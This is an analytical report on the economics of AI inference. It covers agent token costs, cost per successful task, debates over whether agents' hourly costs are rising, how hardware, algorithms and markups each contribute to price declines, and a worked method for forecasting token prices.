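The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, so its log growth rate is the sum of theirs. If the price per token halves every year, the cost of a task stays the same when tokens per task double each year and rises by 50 per cent a year when they triple.

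Tokens per task grow because newer models reason for longer and because harder tasks take more steps. Extra steps can be surprisingly expensive because an agent resends the whole conversation each time. If every step adds k tokens, the input over n steps is

k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the agent resends all of them at every step, a 20-step task needs 420,000 input tokens and a 40-step task needs 1.64 million, nearly four times as many. Caching makes most of these tokens cheap, and some agents replace old steps with a summary, but the cost can still grow faster than the number of steps. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of eight models on coding tasks, notes that even simple problems can use many tokens. The models were somewhat able to identify expensive tasks in advance but could not reliably predict the exact cost.

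Failed attempts also cost money. A review of ways to measure AI ability by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI agents, describes cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. This is the expected cost of a correct answer if attempts are independent and the buyer can recognise a success. In principle, the cost per attempt and the cost per success can move in opposite directions.

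| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 | down 50% |
| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | up 400% |
| Cost per attempt | $2.00 | $5.00 | up 150% |
| Success rate | 20% | 80% | |
| Cost per success | $10.00 | $6.25 | down 38% |

### The cost of the record-setting model

The 3-to-18-fold rise comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who used the same token counts and prices as for their fixed-performance estimates. For each of the same three benchmarks, which cover science, mathematics and software, they took the highest-scoring model at each date and estimated the cost of running the whole benchmark on it.

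A benchmark run that costs $100 today would cost $900 in two years at the low end of the range and $32,400 at the high end. Few models set a record, so the frontier samples contain only seven models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks. For the software benchmark, where cached tokens make up much of the cost, Gundlach and colleagues also had to apply current cache prices to earlier dates.

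Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how much of the progress in scores was associated with higher spending. For GPQA Diamond, they regressed scores on the date, using the same models as in their main price estimates. Adding the cost of the run to the regression roughly halved the estimated yearly improvement. Spending mattered much less for software and mathematics, where record scores rose only 12 per cent and 14 per cent faster, respectively, than cost-adjusted scores. They suggest that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, improved those skills without directly making inference more expensive.

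Together, the two trends make the newest performance expensive compared with last year's. If a record score costs three times as much as it did a year ago, and last year's record score now costs a fifth of what it did then, the new record costs 15 times as much as the old one does today. This estimate uses the low end of both ranges.

### Ord on the hourly cost of agents

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether agents were getting more expensive relative to the work they do. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of running the model on a task of that length by the length to get an hourly cost. If an agent with a two-hour horizon costs $10 to run on a two-hour task, its hourly cost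 is $5. If the horizon and the cost of the task both triple, the hourly cost stays the same.

METR's total spending was unsuitable because METR often kept running a model long after its performance had stopped improving. Ord instead used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reached at different budgets, and marked two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. The "saturation point" is where a 10 per cent larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1 per cent.

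The models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3) at their sweet spots, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

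Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of agents would fall increasingly behind METR's trend. But the chart covered few models, Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date, and the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models appeared to be estimates based on the older o1. Ord warned that their true costs might be several times lower.

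### Denain on waiting for the price to fall

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026. Denain agreed that harder tasks often need longer outputs, and that users pay for these every time, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users. But Denain objected that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best when it came out, so the comparison cannot show how much cheaper the same ability becomes later.

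In Denain's example from FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token had become more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold per year. The usual worry is the opposite, that the total cost will rise even as tokens get cheaper.

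Denain also imagined software that would cost $50,000 to build with the first AI capable of building it. If the cost fell tenfold per year, it would be $500 after two years. If it fell fivefold per year, the lower end of Denain's range, it would be $2,000.

Much of this disagreement is about which quantity to measure. Ord was describing the cost of an ability when it first appears, and had already written that buyers would need to wait for it to come down. Denain was describing what happens during the wait. They can both be right, but Ord's conclusion also requires the wait to get longer. If a new ability starts out R times too expensive to be worth using, and its cost falls by a factor of F per year, then

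wait in years = ln(R)/ln(F)

Suppose a new ability initially costs R times what users can afford, and its price falls by a factor of F each year. If R is 10, the ability becomes affordable after 1.4 years when F is 5 and after one year when F is 10. If R stays at 10 for each new generation, practical use trails the frontier by a constant interval. If R triples every year, the wait grows by six to eight months each year. The rising hourly costs that Ord reports are evidence that R is rising.

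### Comparison with human labour

However, a 2026 reanalysis of METR's data found that, in successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50 per cent horizon, inference with current frontier models typically cost about 3 per cent of what a person would have cost. That share showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

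Part of the gap comes from what each method counts. Ord's method divides the maximum budget per task by the time horizon, but many tasks use only a small part of that budget. The budget also has to cover successful runs on tasks longer than the horizon, because those successes help determine the horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range took a budget of more than $10 per task. Ord's figure is therefore closer to the budget needed to reproduce METR's headline result than to the usual cost of an hour's work.

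The disagreement about the trend is factual, and the reanalysis has better evidence because it uses individual runs and more models. Its weaknesses are that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, and that it estimates costs from total token counts, which do not separate input from output. Including failed runs noticeably raised the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3 but had little effect on the costs of most other models.

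Even when inference costs 3 per cent as much as human labour, failed attempts and checking can make the finished work cost much more. A two-hour task costs $240 at Ord's rate for an engineer, so an attempt at 3 per cent costs $7.20. If half the attempts fail and failures cost as much as successes, each success takes $14.40 of inference. If an engineer also spends 15 minutes checking every attempt, that adds $60 per success. The total is then $74.40, about 31 per cent of the human cost, and cheaper tokens would reduce only the $14.40 spent on inference.

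Agents compare less well with people on open-ended work. In July 2026, METR (2026) tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. METR estimated the budget above which a person achieves more than an agent with the same money. This was zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which found no real improvement, and in the thousands of dollars, up to about $3,000, for the best newer models.

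The estimate of the human cost comes largely from interviews with two contributors, and the result covers a single problem. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's set-up was inefficient. The result supports Ord's point that agents get diminishing returns from larger budgets. But the budget at which they can compete with people has grown, which is hard to reconcile with agents becoming steadily worse value at the frontier.

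### Spending per task and per worker in 2026

The choice of model can change the cost of a task as much as a year or more of price changes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared agents on long AI research tasks in June and July. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.790, at a mean cost of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50, and LongCat-2.0 scored lower but cost only $3.90. The scores count the best of three attempts, while the costs are averages for a single attempt, so getting the reported performance would cost about three times as much.

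Some companies now spend very large sums on AI per worker. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said computing costs far more than staff on Catanzaro's team. By April, Uber's engineers had reportedly used up the company's annual AI budget, and some heavy users elsewhere had monthly token bills above $150,000. These are extreme cases that made the news, and the computing bill for Catanzaro's deep-learning team probably covers more than inference.

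Higher spending per worker also doesn't show that each task costs more, because workers may be giving agents more tasks. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), a Microsoft paper, describes usage per person and per agent as growing exponentially while the price per token for a given level of intelligence falls.

In most forecasts for the next few years, usage grows faster than prices fall. The consulting firm Gartner (2026) predicted in August that the inference cost of an agentic workflow, a job an agent does in several steps, would rise more than fivefold through 2028, or roughly double every year from the date of the forecast. In March, Gartner (2026) had predicted that running a model with a trillion parameters would cost providers over 90 per cent less in 2030 than in 2025, a fall of about 37 per cent a year. If both forecasts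 are right and model size stays the same, tokens per workflow would have to triple every year.

That is possible, but Gartner's supporting figures do not establish it. The August release puts the cost of an agentic reasoning model at five or more times that of a basic chatbot, and the March release puts its token use at 5 to 30 times a chatbot's. Both figures compare two products at one date, so they show what a company pays when it switches from chatbots to agents but are little help in predicting how fast the cost of an agent's work will grow afterwards. The August forecast also has no base year or error range, so it is better used as a scenario than as a central estimate.

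### A more expensive product or a different one

Nuclear plants became more expensive, but the electricity they produced stayed the same. The equivalent test for AI is whether the same task, done equally well, costs more than it used to. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on token use. It separates the progress of successive models into three parts: solving new tasks, solving them more reliably, and using fewer output tokens on tasks a model can solve.

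Newer models used significantly fewer output tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks. There was no significant change on the other two, FrontierMath and the expert-knowledge test Humanity's Last Exam. The pattern was similar when McFadyen and colleagues used only tasks that every model had solved. Without that restriction, the comparison could be unfair to newer models, since they also solve harder tasks that need more tokens. Most of the progress came from solving new tasks and solving tasks more reliably.

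They also measured how much a larger token budget raises scores. Raising the limit on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added about 12 percentage points to the average score. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. A buyer who raises the budget for every kind of work will therefore pay for many tokens that barely improve the results.

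Frontier AI is getting more expensive mostly because the product has changed. Tasks that models could already do have become cheaper, while buyers are spending more on tasks that earlier models could not do or did unreliably. But the evidence comes mainly from benchmarks, and Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had risen or fallen across the market.

Some buyers will still see their costs rise. A security company whose opponents use the newest models cannot settle for last year's performance, much as a reactor builder could not ignore new safety rules. Customer service may be another exception. Gartner (2026) predicted in January that by 2030 AI would cost more than $3 per resolved case, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. One reason it gives is that cases will become more complex, which would be a change in the product. But it also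 expects data centres to become more expensive and subsidised prices to end, which would raise the cost of even simple cases.

A company with harder tasks cannot rely on the fixed-performance price. It has to estimate the tokens per attempt, the success rate and the cost of checking, and decide how much a success is worth. Extrapolating the 3-to-18-fold yearly rise in cost assumes that buyers will pay any price for the next record score.

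## Separating hardware, software and profit margins

The price of an AI answer can fall because chips get cheaper, because models need less computing, or because sellers accept smaller profits. A fivefold drop caused by better algorithms may well continue, but one caused by two companies competing for customers will end once they have no profit left to give up. Even a rough estimate of how much each cause contributed therefore helps a forecaster judge how long a price trend can last.

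### Rates that add

One way to split the price of a fixed level of performance is

price = hardware cost per operation × operations per unit of performance × markup

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The count includes operations a chip could have done while it waited for data, because somebody pays for that time too. A unit of performance could be one benchmark question answered at a set accuracy. The markup is the price divided by the cost of the computing, so a seller with a markup of 2 charges twice that cost, and one with a markup below 1 sells at a loss.

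Because the three terms multiply, their log rates add. Suppose that in one year hardware costs fall by a factor of 1.4, the number of operations models need falls by a factor of 3, and the markup falls by a factor of 1.2. The log rates are −0.34, −1.10 and −0.18, which add up to −1.62, so the price falls by a factor of about 5.

In coal-fired electricity, by contrast, the costs of fuel and construction add, so the slowest-falling part eventually makes up most of the total. When the terms multiply, one that stops improving doesn't limit how far the others can lower the price. If hardware in the example stopped improving, the price would still fall by a factor of 3.6 a year for as long as the other two trends lasted. AI prices can therefore keep falling while chip prices stay flat, as long as developers keep finding ways to use fewer operations.

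Some AI costs do add, however. Hardware cost is the sum of what is spent on chips, memory, electricity and buildings. The formula also leaves out overheads unrelated to computing, such as billing and customer support. These overheads hardly matter when an answer costs 30 cents, but at the $0.0004 per question that GPT-5.6 Luna reached on GPQA Diamond, an overhead of $0.0001 would be a quarter of the price.

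### Chip prices and chip rents

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of a given amount of computing has therefore fallen by 33 per cent a year, a log rate of −0.40, which is a little slower than the median for Farmer and Lafond's four hardware technologies. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending. Someone with data only up to mid-2024 could have concluded that AI chips had stopped getting cheaper.

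Much of the improvement reaches only buyers of new chips. Epoch AI compares each chip's performance per dollar with that of an H100, the main Nvidia chip before Blackwell, at its 2025 price. In early 2023, the ratio was 0.63 for the older A100 and 0.80 for the H100, so a buyer who chose the H100 got 27 per cent more performance for the same money.

Many companies rent chips by the hour, and in 2026 rents went up. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 per cent rise in H100 rents, although customers had been installing that chip since early 2023 and much better ones were available. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that 75 providers post. The table gives median hourly rents without a long-term contract.

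| Chips, by release date | October 2024 | November 2026 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later (such as the B200) | $2.12 | $5.45 | +57% |
| 2020 to 2023 (such as the H100) | $1.35 | $1.60 | +8% |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 | −22% |

The 57 per cent figure overstates the rise for any particular chip, because each median covers whatever providers listed that month, and expensive models such as the B300 joined the newest group after October 2024. The middle group is more informative because its rents rose, even though rents for chips several years old would normally fall as better ones arrive.

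Token prices moved in the opposite direction. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* put the average price paid at 65 cents per million tokens on 21 November, down from 79 cents a week earlier and more than $2 in late May. On the same day, the company's rental indices were $1.64 an hour for the A100, $3.10 for the H100, $6.94 for the B200 and $7.59 for the B300. Neither chips nor algorithms improve by 18 per cent in a week, so price cuts, switching between models or changes in the index's coverage must explain most of that week's fall.

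Rents can rise even as chips improve, because they depend on how many chips are available as well as on what chips cost to make. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand for chips partly to Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter. Supply could not grow as quickly. Stewart reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

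Higher rents and lower token prices both reduce the margin of a company that rents its chips. If the rent rises by 40 per cent and the token price halves, the company has to serve 2.8 times as many tokens per chip-hour to keep the same markup. Newer chips can help even though they cost more per hour. A B200 rented for 2.2 times as much as an H100, so it was cheaper for any job that it did more than 2.2 times as fast.

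The right hardware price for the formula depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Rents are better for the next year or so, because they are what a company without its own chips has to pay. Over a longer period, chip prices are probably the better guide, because high rents encourage people to buy chips and rent them out. A market forecast may also soon be available for comparison. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the exchange operator CME would list futures on H100 and B200 rents. A futures price roughly reflects the rent that traders expect at a later date, although buyers may pay extra for protection against an increase.

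### Memory and electricity

Computer memory (DRAM) has one of the fastest-falling prices in the historical data, with a log rate of about −0.45, but its price rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes this rise, and a rise in the price of the flash memory used for storage, to demand for AI. Even with that trend, a volatility of 0.3, which is typical of the hardware group, would make the price of DRAM rise by chance in about one year out of fifteen.

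A memory shortage can also make AI chips scarce. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, as the bottleneck in AI chip production. It uses expected shipments of this memory to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make through 2027.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a chip. Suppose an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.3 kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity then costs 13 cents an hour, about 4 per cent of the $3.10 rent, so doubling the electricity price would add little to the cost of a token.

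Power matters more because it limits how many chips a company can run. Artificial Analysis says available power and energy costs increasingly constrain AI capacity. Its AgentPerf benchmark replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports that, in the first results, a Blackwell system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H100's generation. That is a manufacturer's best case, but if it held generally, each agent would need 95 per cent less electricity. Phillips still expects providing AI to become more expensive because of higher borrowing costs and growing opposition to data centres.

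### The Inference Performance Index

Operations per second, the usual measure of a chip's performance, can be a poor guide to inference speed. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units often sit idle until the data arrive. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. It can do no more operations per second, yet Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay from an investment firm, puts its output on a model with 70 billion parameters at up to 1.9 times the H100's.

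Memory capacity matters as well. Wing calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the operator has to compress the model or split it between servers, whereas eight H200s can hold all of it.

Agents strain memory even more because they depend heavily on caching. SemiAnalysis explains that the system must send each request to a chip that holds the right cached results, or move the results between chips quickly. Long conversations can fill the fast memory and force the system to use slower kinds.

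For these reasons, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales data and found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

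Much of the growth in both numbers came from buying more chips, so neither is a rate of price decline. Because both cover the same purchases, dividing one by the other removes the effect of quantity. This shows that each unit of computing power provided about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier. If the same ratio applied to chip performance per dollar, which grows 1.49-fold per year according to Epoch AI, inference capacity per dollar would be growing about 2.6-fold per year. (Computing capacity grew at the same rate, but this is a coincidence.) The calculation is rough, since the data cover different periods and agents use memory more heavily than short questions do. But it suggests that a forecaster who measures hardware only by operations per second will credit software with progress that came from better memory.

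### How software reduces the computing needed

The arithmetic needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses. Better data and longer training let developers fit the same ability into a smaller model, which is one reason a cheap model can match an expensive one from two years earlier. Distillation also helps, because a small model can learn a skill more directly from a larger model's answers than from ordinary text.

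Sparse activation reduces the arithmetic a model does for each token, but not the memory needed to hold the model. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. If it has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, it needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic of an equally large model that uses them all.

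Among open models in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models offered many of the best combinations of price and GPQA Diamond score at moderate and high cost. Dense models, which use every parameter for every token, were the most cost-efficient at the lowest scores. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an expert may have to reach a certain size to be useful, so dividing an already small model into experts wouldn't help. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

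Lower-precision arithmetic uses fewer bits for each number, so the chip has less data to read. If its circuits support the format, the chip can also do more operations per second. This blurs the boundary between hardware and software, since a developer can't get the full benefit of 4-bit arithmetic from a chip designed for 16-bit numbers.

Batching means serving many requests at once. Suppose a model takes up 70 gigabytes and the chip reads 3.5 terabytes per second. Each token requires reading the whole model, which takes 20 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens per second. If each reading produces one token for each of 50 users, the chip generates 2,500 tokens per second in total, and the hardware cost per token falls by 98 per cent. In practice, every user's conversation also needs memory, and larger batches eventually slow down everybody's answers, which Tom's Hardware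 describes as a choice between fast and cheap.

Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) point out in *InferenceMAX™* that new chips bring a jump in performance each year, while the software that runs models on them improves continuously. But some software gains have a limit. If representing each number with 4 bits instead of 16 cut costs fourfold over three years, it would contribute a factor of 1.6 per year, or more than 40 per cent of a threefold yearly improvement on a log scale. Only two more halvings are possible before each number is down to a single bit, after which developers would need new ideas to sustain the old rate.

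### Isolating the contribution of algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure software progress, which they call algorithmic progress, by removing the effects of hardware and profit margins from the price trend. They define it broadly to include better training data, distillation and sparse activation.

1. They kept only open-weight models. Competition between the companies that host them should hold the price close to the cost of the computing, so a falling markup should have little effect on the trend.
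2. They fitted the same regression as for all models, with the score held constant.
3. They divided the yearly price reduction by the yearly improvement in hardware, a factor of 1.43.

| Benchmark | All models, times cheaper per year | Open models | Open models, hardware removed | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 to 7.9 |

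The two benchmarks give similar results for open models, and these results produce the estimate of about 3 times per year. Too few open models had scores on SWE-bench Verified to repeat the exercise for software engineering.

The assumed rate of hardware improvement affects the result considerably. The factor of 1.43 assumes that the cost of a given performance falls by 30 per cent a year. Gundlach and colleagues took this rate from a 2024 Epoch AI analysis by Robi Rahman. However, the analysis's title gives 30 per cent as the annual growth in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. The table shows what the open-model trends imply under these and other hardware rates.

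| Assumption about hardware | Hardware factor | Algorithms, GPQA Diamond | Algorithms, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per operation stays flat | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Performance per dollar grows 30% | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Cost falls 30% | 1.43 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Performance per dollar grows 49% | 1.49 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| The same, adjusted for memory and communication | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The lowest row mixes data from different years, but other evidence also suggests a rate below 3 times per year. Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with an experimental study by Saad-Falcon and others, which found that energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware, or about 1.8-fold per year.

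The result depends even more on which models the sample includes. When Gundlach and colleagues added the open models that cost more and scored lower than an earlier open model, and removed the hardware trend, the factor was 1.9 for AIME and 0.85 for GPQA Diamond. A factor of 0.85 would mean that the computing needed for a given score had increased. The main estimates still suit a buyer who always picks the cheapest adequate model, but a factor of 3 is a poor estimate of progress for the typical open model.

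Commenters on the forum LessWrong asked whether the result held on more benchmarks. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues answered that results from two others, SciCode and Humanity's Last Exam, were broadly similar but much noisier, and that one of their methods had only two data points for GPQA Diamond scores above 70 per cent. The first step is also open to question, because companies that host open models can sell at a loss to win customers. A growing discount would then appear in the regression as better algorithms.

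A factor of 3 is still a reasonable central value, since it lies near the middle of the plausible hardware adjustments. Anything from about 1.5 to 5 seems defensible, given the statistical intervals and the choice of hardware rate.

### Competition, subsidies and losses

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated the effect of shrinking markups by comparing the price trends for closed and open models. If all models are used instead of closed ones, the figures above give a ratio between the two trends of about 1.2 for GPQA Diamond and 2.5 for AIME. A company charges the same price per token for mathematics as for chemistry, so a falling markup should affect both benchmarks similarly. The ratio therefore probably also reflects other things, such as closed models improving faster at mathematics or the two samples containing different models.

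For open models, a forecaster can estimate the markup more directly. The InferenceMAX benchmark runs several of them on different chips every night and calculates the total cost of ownership per million tokens. Dividing a host's price by that cost gives an approximate markup. This method doesn't work for most closed models, because outsiders don't know how large they are or how their owners run them.

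The evidence on closed models is mostly indirect. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices during 2026 to cheap open models and the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and writes that the industry's costs increasingly exceed what it can charge. Epoch AI found in February that computing accounts for most of AI companies' expenses. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has grown about fourfold per year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

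A company can lose this much while selling tokens above cost, because it also spends heavily on training and research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns $10 billion from tokens that cost $5 billion to serve, and spends another $8 billion on developing new models. It loses $3 billion, even though it sells tokens for twice what they cost to serve, a markup of 2. If investors stopped covering the loss, the company could cut research instead of raising prices. Cutting research would not end the losses of a company that sells tokens below cost, because every extra sale adds to them.

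Shrinking markups can lower prices only by a limited amount. If a seller charges three times its costs and competition forces its price down to cost over two years, prices fall threefold, or by a factor of 1.7 per year. To continue the trend for two more years, the seller would have to cut its price to a third of its costs and lose $2 for every dollar of revenue. Investors might cover the losses for a while, but the subsidy per token would have to grow each year to keep prices falling at the same rate. If the threefold fall took ten years instead of two, prices would fall by only about 10 per cent a year.

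The hardware cost also includes profit margins, because chipmakers and rental companies charge more than they spend. When chip rents rose in 2026, some of the profit from inference moved from AI companies to chip owners. If chips become plentiful again, rents could fall and lower token prices. That would also be a one-off gain, though it could last for several years.

### Accounting for a 13-fold fall

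The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 13-fold per year in Emberson and Roodman's data. If algorithms account for a factor of 3 and hardware for 1.4, together they explain a 4.2-fold fall, which leaves a factor of about 3.1 (13/4.2) unexplained.

| Part | Times cheaper per year | Log rate | Share of the total log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3 | −1.10 | 43% |
| Hardware | 1.4 | −0.34 | 13% |
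| Everything else | 3.1 | −1.13 | 44% |
| Total | 13 | −2.56 | 100% |

Prices for the best open models fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold per year in total. Dividing 13 by that trend leaves a factor of 2.8. This remainder barely depends on how progress is divided between algorithms and hardware, because crediting more of the open-model decline to better memory means crediting less to algorithms.

Shrinking markups cannot plausibly explain all of the remainder. A factor of 3.1 per year compounds to about 30 over three years, so sellers who now charge only what computing costs them would have had to charge 30 times their costs at the start. Selection probably explains some of it, since the lowest price tends to fall as more companies enter the market. Measurement may explain more, because small models can do better on benchmarks than on other work, and because the 13-fold figure covers different years and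 mostly different tests from the estimate for algorithms. Closed models may also have progressed faster than open ones.

The trend for older scores supports the idea that much of the remainder is temporary. Roodman and Bye found that two years after a model first reached a score, the price of that score was falling 4.7-fold per year, close to the 4.2-fold fall that algorithms and hardware explain in this example. The match could be partly luck, because both numbers are so uncertain, but it fits Roodman and Bye's suggestion that competition removes an early markup. If that is right, the remainder would add little to the price fall for an ability this established. A buyer should then expect the price to fall by about 76 per cent a year rather than 92 per cent, or by 67 per cent if hardware costs stay flat.

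## Making and checking a forecast of AI inference prices

A company pays $10 in December 2026 for a batch of AI work and wants to know what the same batch will cost in December 2028. Extending the published price trends gives prices from 6 cents to $8.69. The company can narrow that range by deciding exactly what it is buying and allowing for likely changes in those trends. The word "assumed" marks every input below that comes from judgement instead of data.

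### Extending each series for two years

| Series | Times cheaper per year | Times cheaper after two years | $10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark score, average | 13 | 169 | $0.06 |
| Fixed score, two years after a model first reached it | 4.7 | 22 | $0.45 |
| Better algorithms and hardware only | 4.2 | 18 | $0.57 |
| List prices at constant capability (hedonic, log rate −0.51) | 1.67 | 2.8 | $3.61 |
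| Median of four hardware technologies (log rate −0.48) | 1.62 | 2.6 | $3.83 |
| List prices of unchanged models (matched-model, log rate −0.07) | 1.07 | 1.15 | $8.69 |

Each row describes a different purchase, so averaging them would give a price that nobody pays. The last row applies if the company must keep one approved model, and one of the first three applies if it can switch to any model that does the job. A company that always wants the highest-scoring model needs a different forecast, because the cost of setting benchmark records has been rising.

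The forecast has to start from December's price. After the price cuts of 2026, customers of OpenAI's Luna models paid about a tenth of June's price, so a forecast based on June's price could already be ten times too high at the beginning of the two years.

### Token volumes

Forecasting with Wright's law requires cumulative production, and nobody publishes that total for the whole industry. Google has released the longest run of figures. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) put the monthly volume across all Google products at 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3,200 trillion in May 2026. Google's *Q3 earnings call* gives monthly figures of 980 trillion for July 2025 and 1,300 trillion for October 2025.

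Google separately reports the tokens that customers process through its application programming interface (API), which lets developers use its models in their own software. The investor Tunguz quotes 7 billion tokens a minute for the third quarter of 2025 and 10 billion for the fourth. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports nearly 32 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

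Growth elsewhere looks even faster. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports that China's daily total rose from roughly 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) reports that the marketplace OpenRouter handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, 20 times as many as at the start of the year.

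| Volume | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 to May 2025 | 49-fold |
| Google, all products | May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7-fold |
| Google, API only | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 4.6-fold |
| China | Early 2024 to March 2026 | 1,400-fold, or about 30-fold per year |
| OpenRouter | January to early September 2026 | 20-fold in eight months |

Some of OpenRouter's growth came from customers who moved there from other sellers, so Google's record is the better basis for an estimate. Google's cumulative output rose 14-fold, from about 1.5 quadrillion tokens in May 2025 to 21 quadrillion in May 2026, assuming that its volume grew steadily between announcements and grew at the same rate before May 2024 as in the following year.

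That pace is unlikely to last. Google's monthly volume grew at a rate of 4.7-fold a year between October 2025 and May 2026, close to the growth rate of its API traffic. If monthly volume keeps growing at that rate, cumulative output will grow about fivefold in the year to May 2027. Reasonable round numbers for annual growth are therefore tenfold for the recent past and fourfold for the near future.

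### The learning rates these volumes imply

Under steady growth, the exponent in Wright's law is the rate of price decline divided by the growth rate of cumulative production, both in logs. If prices fall 13-fold a year while production grows tenfold, the exponent is ln(13)/ln(10), or 1.11, which is a learning rate of 54 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for the other series.

| Price series | Learning rate if cumulative output grows tenfold a year | If it grows fourfold a year |
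|---|---|---|
| Fixed score, average | 54% | 72% |
| Fixed score, two years old | 37% | 54% |
| Hedonic | 14% | 23% |
| Matched-model | 2% | 3% |

Half of the 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied had learning rates between 23 and 44 per cent. AI's learning rate could therefore be exceptionally high, ordinary or close to zero, depending on the row and column. Anyone who quotes a learning rate for AI should also give the price series and production estimate behind it.

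A few years of data are not enough to tell whether Wright's law holds for AI either. When output grows steadily, the law can't be distinguished from a time trend, and Google's growth was not uneven enough to separate the two. By the estimate above, cumulative output grew 49-fold in the year to May 2025 and 14-fold in the year after. If experience alone drove prices and they fell 13-fold a year on average, they should have fallen about 21-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Those two rates differ by about one log unit. With an assumed quarterly volatility of 0.35, chance alone would typically produce a gap of that size between any two years.

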